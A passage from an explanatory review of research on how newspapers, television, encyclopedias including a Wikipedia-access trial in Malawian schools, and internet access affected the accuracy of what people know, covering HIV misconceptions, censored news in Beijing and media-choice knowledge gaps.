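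A match between districts and television markets did not reliably help people to name a candidate. People in well-matched television markets were much more likely to say they had heard about their representative on television, but that did not clearly translate into remembering the name. (People are also bad at remembering where they heard something.)

Both newspaper studies fit the account of opportunity, ability and motivation. Pittsburgh's voters lost one of many sources of national news, so their opportunity to learn it barely changed. Voters in badly matched counties had fewer chances to read about their own representative and knew less about them. The redrawn borders changed only what the papers covered, so interested people choosing to read more cannot explain the result.

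### Television

The first American television stations opened in different cities at different times, and two interruptions made the timing more haphazard. The government banned new stations during the Second World War. In 1948 it stopped issuing licences again because stations in neighbouring cities were interfering with each other, and it did not resume until 1952. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2007), in *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores*, linked the opening dates to the scores of more than 300,000 pupils in the sixth, ninth and twelfth grades, tested in a 1965 national survey. Early cities were about five times larger than late ones and had incomes 24% higher, so they adjusted for both and compared children of different ages in the same area.

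Each extra year of television before starting school raised scores by about 0.02 standard deviations, so five years would add about 0.1. Chance could produce a gain that small, but the data rule out a loss greater than about 0.03 per year. The ninth and twelfth graders also took a general knowledge test, the closest any of the television studies came to measuring accuracy directly. The gains in general knowledge and reading were borderline statistically significant. These gains were largest for children whose families did not mainly speak English at home, children whose mothers had not finished high school, and non-white children.

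In later decades, commercial television had worse effects in two European countries. In *Television, Cognitive Ability, and High School Completion*, Hernæs, Markussen and Røed (2019) used the uneven spread of cable across Norwegian municipalities to study its effects. They found that boys who grew up with more commercial television had lower cognitive ability and were less likely to finish high school. They think light entertainment replaced more stimulating activities.

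Silvio Berlusconi's entertainment network, Mediaset, reached some areas of Italy earlier than others in the early 1980s. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) found that people who had watched Mediaset as children were less cognitively sophisticated and less civic-minded as adults. Areas that got the network early were also more likely to vote for Berlusconi's party when he first ran for office in 1994, and the difference lasted for five elections.

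*The Cultural (Even More Than Political) Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Angelucci and De Sio, 2023) proposes that entertainment television influenced Italians' votes by promoting particular values, not by weakening their thinking and making them easier to persuade. If so, the votes are weak evidence of what people knew. This would not cast doubt on the lower cognitive scores, but cognitive ability is not knowledge, though it affects how much people learn from what they later read or watch.

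The closest evidence on radio is about voting, which people can do without knowing more. Snyder and Strömberg cite an earlier estimate by Strömberg that the spread of radio between 1920 and 1940 raised votes per head in elections for state governor by about 5.5%. They also cite Gentzkow's estimate that television later reduced turnout in House elections, which he attributes to people giving up newspapers and radio for a less informative medium. Neither estimate measures how accurately people knew things, but they suggest that television took attention away from sources that covered politics better.

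### Why the effects differ

The effect of television on what children learn depends on what they would otherwise have been doing. As a rough rule:

change in knowledge = hours moved to the new medium × (what an hour of it teaches − what an hour of the old activity taught)

The same television programme can help one child's vocabulary and harm another's, depending on what it replaces. Suppose an hour of television teaches a child three new words. A child who would otherwise have spent that hour kicking a ball, and learned one word, ends up two words ahead, while a child who would have read with a parent, and learned five, ends up two words behind.

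Surveys from the time give some idea of what American children gave up for television. In 1959 researchers compared two similar towns in western Canada, only one of which had television. First graders in that town watched for an hour and 40 minutes a day. They spent 35 fewer minutes listening to the radio, 33 fewer playing, 20 fewer reading or watching films and 13 fewer sleeping than children in the other town. Much of what television replaced was not especially educational, which may be why Gentzkow and Shapiro found larger gains for children whose parents had read to them less. The same pattern appears in Norway, where Hernæs and colleagues estimate that television did the most harm to boys from more educated families, who probably had the most to lose.

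Norway and Italy also already had public television when the commercial channels arrived. Italian families in the 1980s were getting an additional network that showed only entertainment, whereas many American families in 1950 had been choosing whether to have television at all. Some of the time Italians spent watching the new network probably came from more informative programmes, as well as from books and homework.

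The content of a medium matters most when people are not looking for information. *Incidental learning* means picking up facts one did not set out to learn, as when someone reads a headline on the way to the football scores. It takes almost no effort, so people can learn the facts without being motivated to. Snyder and Strömberg think most people learn about local politics this way. Their evidence is consistent with this, since knowledge rose when papers happened to print more about a representative. But it does not prove it, because the surveys don't show why people bought the paper, and readers who already cared about politics may have done most of the learning.

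If incidental learning is important, the number of alternatives matters as well as their quality. When there are only two channels and both show the news at six, someone waiting for a comedy will probably see some news. An all-entertainment network gives that person something else to watch. More choice can also widen the gap in knowledge between people who like news and people who don't, a worry that grew with the internet.

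People can also pick up false beliefs incidentally. A German magistrate who never opened the *Malleus* could hear that the next town had tried a dozen witches and conclude that there were witches nearby. Printing made such a belief easier to spread, and the endorsements at the front of the *Malleus* made it easier to trust, but the technology did not favour true books over false ones. Any improvement printing made to accuracy depended on what people chose to print and on other people checking it.

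### Confidence

None of these studies measures calibration. Gentzkow and Shapiro had data on how many questions the pupils got right, but not on how sure the pupils were. Snyder and Strömberg found that people who saw less coverage of their representative were less willing to rate the representative or say where he or she stood politically. Those people may have known how little they knew, but "don't know" is an ambiguous answer, and the survey did not ask the people who did answer how sure they were.

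Witch trials give indirect evidence of how firmly people held a false belief. Graham found that people today often hold wrong answers loosely, even when they claim to be certain. Trying someone for witchcraft was expensive and could set off unrest, so a city that did it probably had leaders who firmly believed in witchcraft, or who at least found it useful to act as though they did.

Mondak came closest to measuring confidence, by asking voters how much they had known about the candidates by the end of the campaign, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 3 (a great deal). For the House races, Pittsburgh's voters rated themselves at 1.72 and Cleveland's at 1.97. Pittsburgh's voters probably did know less about those races, given what Snyder and Strömberg found about local coverage, but Mondak did not test this. For the presidential race, Pittsburgh's voters rated themselves slightly higher than Cleveland's,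 at 2.67 against 2.54, even though they did no better on the factual questions about the campaign. The difference is small, and the two cities may have used the scale differently, but this is the only result here that compares people's ratings of their own knowledge with a test of it.

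## Encyclopedias: how accurate they were and what access to them changed

Newspapers and television give people facts they didn't ask for, whereas people usually open an encyclopedia to look up something they already want to know. An encyclopedia can therefore fail to make the public's knowledge more accurate either because its entries are wrong or because the people who need them never read them. The evidence on whether entries are accurate comes mostly from comparing encyclopedias with expert opinion, and the best evidence on whether people read the entries they need comes from an experiment in Malawi.

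### Wikipedia and Britannica

In December 2005 the journal *Nature* compared science entries on the website of *Encyclopædia Britannica*, which commissions articles from scholars and has paid editors, with entries in Wikipedia, the free online encyclopedia that anyone can edit. Wikipedia was four years old, and one of its articles had recently made news by falsely suggesting that a former assistant to Robert Kennedy may have been involved in Kennedy's assassination.

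Nature's reporters picked 50 topics from across the sciences and sent the Wikipedia and Britannica entries on each to an expert, without saying which was which. They asked the experts to list factual errors, critical omissions and misleading statements. In the 42 usable reviews, the experts listed 162 such problems in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about 3.9 and 2.9 per entry. Only eight were serious, such as misinterpreting an important concept, with four in each encyclopedia. The worst pair of entries was on the chemist Dmitry Mendeleev, with 19 errors in Wikipedia and 8 in Britannica.

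Nature summed this up by saying that Wikipedia "comes close" to Britannica. Three months later, Encyclopædia Britannica's *Fatally Flawed* (2006) demanded a retraction. The company did not consider the results close, since Wikipedia's 162 was about a third more than Britannica's 123. It also objected to the method. One expert had received only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article on lipids and criticised it for omissions. Another had reviewed an entry on the aldol reaction, from organic chemistry, that Nature's staff had pieced together from two articles. Nature had also not checked its experts' criticisms, and one of them wrongly objected to Britannica's spelling of the Italian town of Crotone.

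Nature (2006) refused to retract, saying that it had used excerpts from both encyclopedias and that Britannica disputed fewer than half of the 123 points. In a longer reply, Nature accepted that the stitched-together aldol entry might have confused its reviewer, but said that the stitching had not caused two of the four errors found there.

Nature's main defence was that its experts did not know which encyclopedia each entry came from, so their mistakes should have affected both equally. That is a good reason to think the comparison was not biased towards Wikipedia, but it doesn't show that the gap was the right size. If 50 of the criticisms of each encyclopedia were mistaken, the true counts would be 112 for Wikipedia and 73 for Britannica, and Wikipedia would have about 50% more errors, not a third more. The difference would still be about one error per entry.

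Counting all errors equally may also have made Wikipedia look better than it was. Rough Type's *Nature's Flawed Study of Wikipedia's Quality* judges from the published lists that Wikipedia's errors tended to be more substantial, while admitting no expertise in the subjects. Four serious errors in each encyclopedia are too few to settle the matter.

The difference between three and four errors per entry would have mattered little to someone looking up a single fact. If an entry makes 100 factual statements, that is the difference between 97 and 96 correct ones. Most people would get far fewer right from memory.

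### Checks since 2005

Wikipedia changed soon after Nature's count. The English edition was adding about 1,500 articles a day in October 2005, and both encyclopedias corrected some of the entries the experts had criticised. Derksen, Michaud-Leclerc and Souza (2022), in *Restricted Access*, cite Nature's comparison and three later studies, from 2006 to 2015, as evidence that Wikipedia is mostly accurate but incomplete. Its more than 150,000 medical articles seem to be among the better ones. According to a 2020 review, they commonly cite leading journals and consistently get high ratings for quality.

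Other parts of Wikipedia are patchier. *Access to Online Information is Not Sex Education* (Derksen, Michaud-Leclerc and Nordstrom, 2026) reports the grades that Wikipedia's editors gave to pages read by Malawian secondary school students. A grade of B or better means a page has suitable references and is reasonably well written. Of the 3,407 pages about sex and sexuality that the students opened, 15% were graded B or better, compared with 37% of pages on school syllabus topics. These grades are weaker evidence than a blind review, because editors are marking their own encyclopedia. A page can also get a low grade for being short or having few references, even if it contains no mistakes.

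### Encyclopedias in the home

Before the web, many families bought encyclopedias in sets of twenty or thirty volumes, often hoping to help their children at school. There is much less evidence on how owning a set affected what families knew than on how accurate encyclopedias are. A researcher could compare the test scores of children whose families did and did not own a set, but other differences between the families would explain more of any gap than the books would.

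In an invented example, 50 of 100 families are bookish, and their children average 70% on a general knowledge test. The other families' children average 50%. Thirty of the bookish families and ten of the others own an encyclopedia that nobody opens. The owners' children will average 65% and the rest about 57%, so the encyclopedia will seem to have added eight points. Adjusting for income and parents' education would remove some of this difference, but families with the same income and schooling can still differ in how much they like to read. Some parents also buy a set because their child already asks a lot of questions.

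Giving out free encyclopedias by lottery would avoid this problem. The closest experiments gave books to schools. Derksen and colleagues cite several of these and say that they typically had no effect on literacy or exam results, since students are unlikely to read or learn from books that are too hard or don't interest them. Encyclopedias at home may often have been too hard or uninteresting as well, although parents could help with the difficult parts.

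### Wikipedia in four Malawian schools

Derksen's team ran a similar lottery, with Wikipedia instead of printed volumes, in four government boarding schools in Malawi. The schools banned phones and had no internet access, so the researchers controlled what students could see online during term. The study covered all 1,508 students in the last three years of secondary school, most of them teenagers. The researchers randomly chose 301 for Wikipedia access and compared them with the rest.

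From November 2017 to June 2018, each school had a supervised room with 12 internet devices that students could use in the evenings and at weekends. Software blocked every site except Wikipedia and its companion dictionary. Students logged in under anonymous usernames, so they could read about topics such as sex without anyone knowing.

All 301 students used the room. On average they came on 33 days, spent 29 hours there and opened 878 different pages. They spent 22% of their time on pages related to the school syllabus, especially biology, and most of the rest on people, entertainment, music and sport. They did not study or sleep less than other students. They took this time from seeing friends, sport and religious activities, which probably taught them less English than reading did.

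The table shows how access changed final exam scores, in standard deviations, separately for students whose earlier scores in English and biology were below and above the median.

| Exam | All students | Lower-scoring half | Higher-scoring half |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | +0.10 | +0.20 | 0.00 |
| Biology | +0.06 | +0.14 | −0.03 |

An effect of 0.20 moves an average student from the 50th to about the 58th percentile. The researchers estimate that access closed a fifth of the gap in English between the two halves. The overall gain in biology is small enough that it could be due to chance, and they found no reliable change in other subjects.

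The overall gain in English only just passes the usual test for statistical significance, and the team did not register the trial until seven months after the students lost access. Derksen (2019), in *Information, Education and Social Networks*, names English and biology as the main outcomes. The team reports that it chose them before the experiment began, in its application for ethical approval. Before the lottery, the researchers also made sure that both groups had similar shares of stronger and weaker students, so they probably planned the comparison between stronger and weaker students before seeing the results.

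The English exam tests vocabulary, grammar and writing, so the gain probably came from reading a lot of English, whatever the subject. Of opportunity, ability and motivation, Wikipedia improved students' ability, by giving them something they wanted to read. The biology result is closer to a gain in unaided accuracy, because that exam requires students to remember many facts.

The researchers also measured how accurately students answered when they could look things up. They handed students an internet device and asked how many stars there are in the Milky Way. Within two minutes, 58% of the students with Wikipedia access had found the answer, against 39% of those without. In another test, each student drew one news question and one academic question from a hat and kept the slips, knowing that right answers would win a prize about two weeks later. Among students without access, 51% got the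 news question right and 57% the academic one. The shares were 9 and 11 percentage points higher, respectively, among students with access.

These gains probably understate Wikipedia's effect, because students without access benefited too. Of those who got the news question right, 70% had learned the answer from a friend, and students without access often asked someone who had it to search for them. This is a simple case of transactive memory, in which students only had to know who could find the answer.

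The benefits lasted after the school year ended. A year of access raised students' scores in later national exams by 0.14 standard deviations, raised the share who qualified for university by 7.2 percentage points and doubled the share who enrolled. To qualify for a public university, students need a credit (a grade well above a bare pass) in at least six subjects, including English. *Long-Run Analysis Plan for Education Outcomes* predicted gains only for the lower-scoring half, and that half did gain most. Girls also gained more than boys, but the plan did not predict this, so it needs more confirmation. The effect grew after the students lost access, perhaps because better English helped them learn more from later lessons.

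### Four facts about pregnancy and HIV

The researchers had expected that students would also use Wikipedia to learn about sexual health, since HIV is the leading cause of death in Malawi. They asked multiple-choice questions about four facts that many Malawians get wrong:

- How many days in each menstrual cycle a woman can become pregnant.
- How likely a person is to catch HIV from having unprotected sex once with an infected partner (less than 1%).
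- Whether treatment stops people with HIV from passing it on (it does, if it reduces the virus to undetectable levels).
- Whether older men are more likely than teenage boys to have HIV (they are).

Mistakes about these facts can be dangerous even when they overstate the risk. An earlier study in Malawi, for example, found that people who think HIV infection is inevitable stop being careful.

All the answers were on Wikipedia, and its HIV/AIDS page had one of the highest grades that editors give. The researchers questioned 599 students, including everyone with access, in May 2018. Afterwards they gave every student a printed sheet with the first three questions and the possible answers, without marking which were right. They asked the questions again, usually two to five weeks later, and added the one about older men. They reached 85% of the students for a third survey between 2023 and 2025,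 by which time most had smartphones and used the internet often.

The table shows how the students without Wikipedia access did in the second and third surveys, and how many percentage points better or worse the students with access did.

| Question | Right without access, 2018 | Effect of access | Right without access, 2023–25 | Effect of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fertile days | 41% | −9 | 38% | −5 |
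| Risk of HIV from one act | 0.4% | +1 | 2% | +1 |
| Treatment prevents transmission | 2% | −1 | 12% | +2 |
| Older men are riskier | 2% | −2 | 8% | −3 |

Access did not help with any of the questions. The negative effects are not reliable either, after allowing for the number of comparisons. In both groups, fewer than 5% of students got any given HIV question right in 2018, and no more than 15% did five to seven years later. A small benefit could easily go unnoticed in a sample this size, but the first survey makes it unlikely that access raised the share of right answers by more than one percentage point on the risk of infection, or five on treatment.

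The students did much worse than they would have by guessing blindly, because most chose the same wrong answer. About two-thirds thought that unprotected sex with an infected partner always transmits HIV, and in 2018 about four-fifths thought that treatment made no difference. This is what Kuklinski and colleagues called misperception, and the students' education probably contributed. Their lower-secondary textbook includes a cautionary tale about a young woman who catches HIV the first time she has sex.

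### Why the students did not look

Derksen and colleagues give two reasons. One is that the students were sure they already knew the answers. Among those who answered wrongly, more than 95% were certain they were right in the first survey, and 87% were in the third. They had the questions on paper, and those with access had the answers in a room nearby, but they saw no reason to check.

The other reason is that Wikipedia has more entertaining things to read. Students with access spent an average of 54 minutes of the school year on pages about sexual activities and behaviours, but six minutes on pages about HIV and other infections. This may be why they did no better on the question about fertile days, although those who got it wrong were a little less certain. Between the first two surveys, the share of correct answers to that question rose from 31% to 41% among students without access, apparently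 because some of them asked a teacher. Students with access did not improve, although the difference between the groups could be chance.

The researchers argue that difficulty and distrust can't explain the result. Most students with access said Wikipedia was easy to use and trustworthy, and they had used it to find answers for the quiz. But students could win a prize for the quiz and not for the HIV questions, and the researchers didn't tell them the HIV questions would be repeated. Lack of motivation might explain some of what the researchers attribute to certainty. Offering half the students a prize for the HIV answers would have helped separate motivation from certainty.

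It is also unclear how certain the students were. When asked where they had learned their answers to the HIV questions, they most often said they had guessed. Graham similarly found that people often claim to be certain of wrong answers they have worked out on the spot. A student who has heard for years that HIV is extremely dangerous might reason that one exposure must be enough.

A reference work answers only the questions that people think to ask, so it reduces ignorance more readily than misperception. Someone who has no idea how HIV treatment works may notice the gap and look it up. Someone who is sure that it does not prevent transmission sees no gap to fill. As a rough rule:

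share of people corrected = share who look it up × chance that they find and accept the right answer

Suppose 100 people have no answer to a question and another 100 are sure of a wrong one. Thirty of the first group look it up, and two of the second do. If everyone who looks has a 96% chance of ending up with the right answer, about 29 people in the first group will learn it, but only two in the second. Raising that chance to 99% would help less than one more person in the first group and almost nobody in the second. Persuading ten more of the confident people to look would correct nearly ten of them. Nature and Britannica argued about accuracy, which on this model mattered less than whether people looked things up, at least for people with confident misconceptions.

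The same rule explains why encyclopedias can be very useful to people who already have questions. *Science is Shaped by Wikipedia*, a randomised trial by Thompson and Hanley, found that adding scientific ideas to Wikipedia led researchers to use those ideas more in their papers. Scientists know what they are looking for, as did the Malawian students who had a quiz question to answer.

Under this rule, access to information can still improve knowledge of HIV. Studies across several African countries have found that the spread of the internet raised knowledge of basic facts about it. The four questions in Malawi, however, were about points on which most people already had a definite, wrong belief.

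### Telling people directly

In the third survey, the researchers gave people information instead of leaving them to look it up. They read out a statement that, according to the United Nations, people whose treatment has made HIV undetectable cannot transmit it. The share who answered the question about treatment correctly rose from just over a tenth to 53%. The researchers also read out a post by an anonymous Twitter user, which put the risk of catching HIV from a single sex act at about 0.1%. The share who answered the question about risk correctly rose from 2% to 13%, and was 15% after a 15-minute break.

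The researchers credit the United Nations' reputation for much of the difference. They may be right, but the two statements concerned different beliefs, and one may have been harder to give up. The researchers also reworded the question about treatment to match the statement more closely, so some people may have repeated what they had just heard without believing it. The last measurement came only 15 minutes later, so it doesn't show whether the correction lasted.

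Other experiments give better evidence that direct correction can change what people do. When researchers in Kenya told teenage girls about the higher risk from older men, some of the girls chose different partners and fewer became pregnant. A study in Botswana also found an effect. Telling people is cheap, but someone has to know which mistake they are making. In Malawi, earlier surveys had identified the misconceptions.

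Correcting people may also make them more likely to look things up. When the researchers asked people why they had or hadn't changed their answers, those who had switched to the right answer after the break were more likely to use words such as "searched", "internet" and "googled". They could have looked up these facts years earlier, but some seem to have done so only after someone told them they were wrong.

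## What happened when people got the internet

The Malawian students could open only one website, and most who were sure of a wrong answer never used it to check. The full internet offers much more to learn, and also more entertainment, more falsehoods and more news that people come across by accident. To study its effects, researchers have handed out access by lottery, compared places that got fast connections at different times, and paid people to give up services they already used.

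### Uncensored news in Beijing

China's government blocks many foreign websites, including Google, Facebook and the *New York Times*. Software that gets round the block is cheap, but only about 3% of Chinese internet users regularly pay for it. To find out how access would affect the rest, Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two Beijing universities in November 2015 and followed them for 18 months. They set aside the 331 who already used such software and randomly divided the other 1,476 into groups.

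About two-thirds of these students got a free 18-month subscription to one of the best programs available. Most of that group also got four months of encouragement to read foreign news. They received newsletters about blocked websites for the first two months, then four quizzes over the next two. The quizzes paid $2.50 for a right answer, which students could find on the front page of the *New York Times*'s Chinese edition. Some students without the software got the same material, to check whether the encouragement alone would change their survey answers, and it hardly did.

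Free access alone had very little effect. Only 55% of the students who got the software without encouragement activated it, while 86% of those who won a free account with a video-streaming service activated the account within a week. Those who used the software regularly spent 79 minutes a day on foreign sites, mainly Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, and almost no time on foreign news.

The newsletters made no difference either. Once the quizzes began, students who had activated the software went from spending almost no time on the *New York Times* to 5.6 minutes a week. They kept reading it for the remaining year of the experiment, after the payments had stopped, and 23% of the encouraged students paid to renew their access when the experiment ended.

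Chen and Yang think the students had ignored foreign news because they underestimated its value. In a companion study, students without the software expected people who had it to do no better on a news quiz. Fear of the authorities probably wasn't what had held the students back, since a few dollars would hardly have overcome it. After the paid quizzes, the encouraged students trusted foreign outlets more and expected to learn more from them. Habit may also have kept them reading, and the experiment can't separate its effect from that of their changed beliefs. The Beijing students seem to have thought there was little to find, unlike the Malawian students, who hadn't looked because they thought they knew the answers.

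### What the students learned and what they got wrong

At the end of the 18 months, Chen and Yang asked seven questions about recent events that the Chinese media had not reported, such as a government scheme to track cars in Xinjiang. Students with both access and encouragement got 0.9 more right than students without, or about 13 percentage points. The subscriptions had run out just before the survey, so the students could not look up the answers on the *New York Times* or Google, and the gain was in unaided accuracy. They did no better or worse on events the Chinese media had covered, so foreign news does not seem to have displaced domestic news.

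The encouraged students were also 42% more likely to have heard of protests such as Hong Kong's Umbrella Movement of 2014. People sometimes say they have heard of things when they haven't, so Chen and Yang also asked about an invented event, the "Tomorrow Revolution", which almost nobody claimed to have heard of.

Knowledge spread only a little from person to person. When a student regularly read foreign news and knew about a censored event, their roommate was about 13 percentage points more likely to know about it too. Many Malawian students got their quiz answers from friends, but they had a prize to win and knew what to ask.

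Chen and Yang also asked students to predict economic figures for 2017, with a bonus for guesses close to the truth. The table compares the average guesses with what happened. The Chinese government's official growth figure for that year was about 6.9%.

| Prediction for 2017 | Other students | Students with access and encouragement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's economic growth | 6.8% | 5.9% | 6.9% |
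| Shanghai share index at year end | about 3,364 | 3,046 | 3,307 |

The better-informed students did worse on both. Their predictions of US economic growth were also 1.2 points higher than the control group's, and further from the true figure. Their confidence in their predictions barely changed.

Three predictions about a single year are not much of a test. Share prices are hard to predict, and some economists doubt China's official growth figures. The averages also hide how far off individual students were, because guesses that are much too high and much too low can average out close to the truth. Still, it is believable that the students learned more about what had happened without getting better at predicting. Foreign newspapers reported facts that Chinese ones left out, but they also took a gloomy view of China's economy, and the students seem to have absorbed both.

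The participants were mostly students at an elite university, and about a quarter dropped out of the study before the last survey, though at similar rates in every group. Students elsewhere might have been less curious or had more to learn.

### Home internet in Peru

Ofer Malamud and colleagues studied younger children in Peru, where a lottery gave some of them laptops with high-speed internet at home, others laptops without internet, and others neither. The children with internet became better at using it, but did no better in maths, reading or school grades. In Malawi, access to a single reference site improved students' English, perhaps because the devices offered nothing more entertaining. Children with the whole internet at home can spend their time on games and videos, and learn little that a school would test.

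### Undersea cables in Africa

Between 2009 and 2012, undersea cables from Europe reached one coastal African country after another and made the internet faster and cheaper. Abbasi (2023), in *Infrastructures, Economic Development and Health*, describes work with Roland Pongou that used the arrival dates much as Gentzkow and Shapiro used the opening of television stations. Abbasi and Pongou compared people who lived very close to the land network that carries internet traffic with people who lived slightly farther away, before and after their country's cable arrived. Survey respondents answered five questions about how HIV spreads and how to prevent it.

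After the cables arrived, people close to the network got more of the five questions right, and almost all of the gain was among women. Women close to the network also became 2.7 percentage points less likely to have HIV, while the change among men was small enough to be chance. Better knowledge and greater use of condoms may partly explain the fall among women. But women also began having sex about half a year earlier and became more likely to have partners outside marriage, which would tend to raise their risk.

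The fall in infections is so large that it casts some doubt on the method. HIV infection is lifelong, so learning how to avoid it can lower the share of people infected only by preventing new cases, and the share usually takes many years to fall that way. Places beside the network may also have changed in other ways, such as getting better clinics.

A more specific reason for doubt is that Abbasi and Pongou followed the design of an earlier study by Hjort and Poulsen, which found that the same cables increased employment. *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa* (Roodman 2024) rechecked that study and found that most of its results did not hold up under reasonable changes, such as a different way of placing the survey locations on the map. The zone that counted as connected was also too narrow to identify reliably from the data, since it is hard to tell whether a village is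 right beside a cable if the survey records its position only to within a few kilometres. Abbasi reports that the HIV results hold when the zone is wider or narrower, which helps, but Roodman's criticism of the locations applies to this kind of data in general.

Toffolutti, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *How the internet increases modern contraception uptake*, analysed surveys of 125,242 women in eight African countries. They proposed that the internet teaches women about contraception, but they measured use, not knowledge. After adjusting for education, wealth and other differences, they found that each step up in how often women went online was associated with a rise of 1.6 percentage points in the share using modern methods.

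To get closer to cause and effect, the researchers then used only the differences in internet use that came from whether a country had an undersea cable and how far its main server was from its largest city. The estimate jumped to 11 points. Both are features of whole countries, so this estimate depends heavily on comparing eight countries that differ in many other ways, including their health services. For women who went online almost every day, the estimate was 54 points, with a plausible range from 13 to 94, which is too wide to be much use.

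The two studies also differ on who benefits most. Toffolutti and colleagues found the largest gains among the least educated women, while Abbasi found the largest falls in HIV infection among educated people in towns. Faster internet probably taught some people basic facts about HIV, but these studies don't reliably show how much it taught them or whom it helped most.

### Leaving Facebook and WhatsApp

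Taking a service away from people shows what they had been learning from it, compared with whatever they do instead. Hunt Allcott and colleagues tried this with Facebook before the 2018 US midterm elections. They asked users how much money they would want to stay off it for four weeks. From those who would accept less than $102, they randomly chose a group and paid them to stay off.

The people who left Facebook scored 0.19 standard deviations lower on a news quiz than those who stayed, enough to move an average person from the 50th to about the 42nd percentile. They spent more time with family and friends and watching television alone, but this did not make up for the news they had lost. Leaving had no clear effect on whether they believed false stories. Few people join Facebook to follow politics, so they had probably learned much of what they knew from it incidentally.

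In a much larger trial, Allcott and another team paid some Facebook and Instagram users to leave for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election. About 20,000 people took part in the Facebook half. Leaving Facebook had no significant effect on the researchers' overall measure of knowledge. On its separate parts, people who left seemed to know less about the news and possibly believed fewer false stories. Facebook may have both reduced ignorance and added misperceptions, in which case a single score would hide both effects. These secondary results are less reliable than the main one.

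False stories also circulate in private messages. Before Brazil's 2022 presidential election, Tiago Ventura and colleagues paid people to avoid images and videos on WhatsApp, the country's main messaging service. They saw fewer false rumours but became no better at judging which rumours were true. One reason may be that people often judge a rumour by whether it fits what they already think, which they can do without having seen it before.

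All of these trials lasted only weeks, and everyone else stayed on the service. A person who leaves Facebook still has friends who repeat what they read there. The results therefore don't show what a country would know if Facebook had never existed.

### Does more choice widen the gap?

In 1970 Phillip Tichenor and two colleagues proposed the *knowledge-gap hypothesis*, which holds that when the media supply more information, people of higher social status take it in faster, so the gap between them and everyone else grows. Markus Prior, who ran the timed quiz experiment with Lupia, later argued that more choice also widens the gap. Cable television and the internet let people with no interest in politics avoid the news they used to see by accident, while people who liked news could have as much as they wanted. Using American surveys that questioned the same people more than once, Prior found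 that what people liked to watch predicted their political knowledge better when they had more to choose from.

*Increased Media Choice and Political Knowledge Gaps* (Haugsgjerd, Hesstvedt and Karlsen, 2021) tested whether these gaps had grown in 18 democracies between 1996 and 2015. The share of people using the internet daily rose from 7% to more than 80% over those years, so any general effect of greater media choice should have had time to appear.

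Their main measure of knowledge was how well people could place their country's largest parties on a scale from left to right, compared with where experts placed them. Each person got a score from 0 to 10. Haugsgjerd and colleagues then measured inequality in each country with the Gini coefficient, which economists normally use for incomes:

Gini coefficient = average difference between the scores of two people picked at random ÷ (2 × average score)

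The Gini coefficient is 0 if everyone knows the same amount. Suppose half of a country's people score 8 and half score 4. Two people picked at random differ by 4 points half the time and by 0 the other half, so the average difference is 2. The Gini coefficient is that difference divided by twice the average score of 6, which is 2 ÷ 12, or about 0.17. If the better-informed half rises to 9 and the other half falls to 3, as Prior's argument implies, the average score stays at 6 but the coefficient rises to 0.25.

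In most of the countries, inequality in knowledge did not rise over time, and it did not rise faster where internet use or broadband grew faster. In France and Germany it fell, because the least knowledgeable fifth of the public improved. The knowledge gap between people with more and less education did not grow either, whether or not the country had a strong public broadcaster.

The United States was a partial exception. Its inequality in knowledge was already high in the 1990s and kept growing, because the least knowledgeable fifth came to know less. But when Haugsgjerd's team used questions about current affairs instead of party positions, the gap between more and less educated Americans did not widen, and Pew's news quizzes had shown only a small widening. The evidence that choice widened the American gap is mixed, and Prior's own studies are still the best support for it.

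The comparison has two weaknesses. First, people may learn in their twenties which parties are on the left and remember it for life, so this kind of knowledge would respond slowly to new media, as the science scores did. The current affairs questions help with that problem and gave similar results, but each survey included only three. Second, Prior's argument is about interest in politics, which the international surveys didn't ask about over the whole period. Haugsgjerd's team could test the argument only in Norway, where neither interest nor education became a better predictor of knowledge between 1997 and 2017.

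Their explanation is that people use the internet less selectively than Prior's argument assumes. Most people stick to a few sites and apps, many of them the same ones other people use, and see news there because friends share it. The Facebook trials support this, since people who left Facebook knew less about the news. This explanation would also explain why the simple model of effort and interest does so badly here, since the model leaves out facts people come across without looking for them.

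In Beijing, the students who had bought their own software before the experiment came from richer and better-connected families, as the knowledge-gap hypothesis would predict. But among the students whom Chen and Yang gave access and encouraged to read, those who knew least at the start gained most. A knowledge gap can therefore widen because some people are more likely to seek out information, even when the information helps the least informed more.

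### Comparing people who use different media

*News Use, Political Knowledge, and Misperceptions in 18 Countries* (Van Aelst, Gehle and colleagues, February 2026) compared people who got their news from different sources. People who used traditional news media, especially public broadcasters, tended to know more about politics. In most countries, people who got news from social media and messaging apps tended to know less and hold more misperceptions.

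Like families who bought encyclopedias, people who choose a source differ from those who don't. Someone may watch the public broadcaster's evening news because they already follow politics closely, and they would have known more than most people even without watching it.

The Facebook trials show that the comparison could be misleading. People who left Facebook in 2018 learned less about the news, when they should have learned more if social media made people less informed. People who depend on social media may know little because they were never very interested in the news, and still know more than they would without it. The comparison and the trials agree somewhat better on misperceptions, since leaving Facebook may have reduced belief in false stories in 2020.

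Van Aelst and colleagues also cite research finding that people learn much less from social media than from traditional news, although they may feel that they are learning. Someone who feels this but learns little would be worse calibrated after an hour of scrolling than before it, even if they had read nothing false.

### Trust in online information

For about 25 years, the Center for the Digital Future at the University of Southern California has asked American internet users how much online information is reliable. Its director, Cole, reports the results in *Trust in online information*.

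| How much online information is reliable | Around 2000 | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most or all | 58% | 40% | 25% |
| About half | 38% | 46% | 51% |
| Little or none | 5% | 16% | 24% |

Trust fell in the early 2000s, had almost recovered by 2006, and then dropped again as social media spread. It reached its lowest point in 2020 and had not recovered by October 2024. Cole blames the growth of misinformation and the decline of newspapers, whose editors used to keep much false information out of the news.

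Other changes may have contributed. About 100 million Americans were not online when the surveys began, and those who went online later may have been more suspicious from the start. Trust in news of all kinds has also fallen. According to eMarketer's *Social platforms overtake news sites, redefining digital media reach*, 37% of people worldwide trusted the news in 2026, the lowest share since tracking began in 2015.

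Lower trust in online information doesn't show that users had become better at judging it. If online information did become less reliable, users were right to trust less of it, but nobody knows what share was reliable in 2000 or in 2020. Cole suspects that many of those who trust about half of it trust the half that their own political side produces. Such a person could give a reasonable answer to the survey and still believe most of the false stories they see. To find out whether users had become better judges, researchers would have to show them particular pages, some accurate and some not, and record which ones they believed.

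## Do people who use a search engine reach the right answer?

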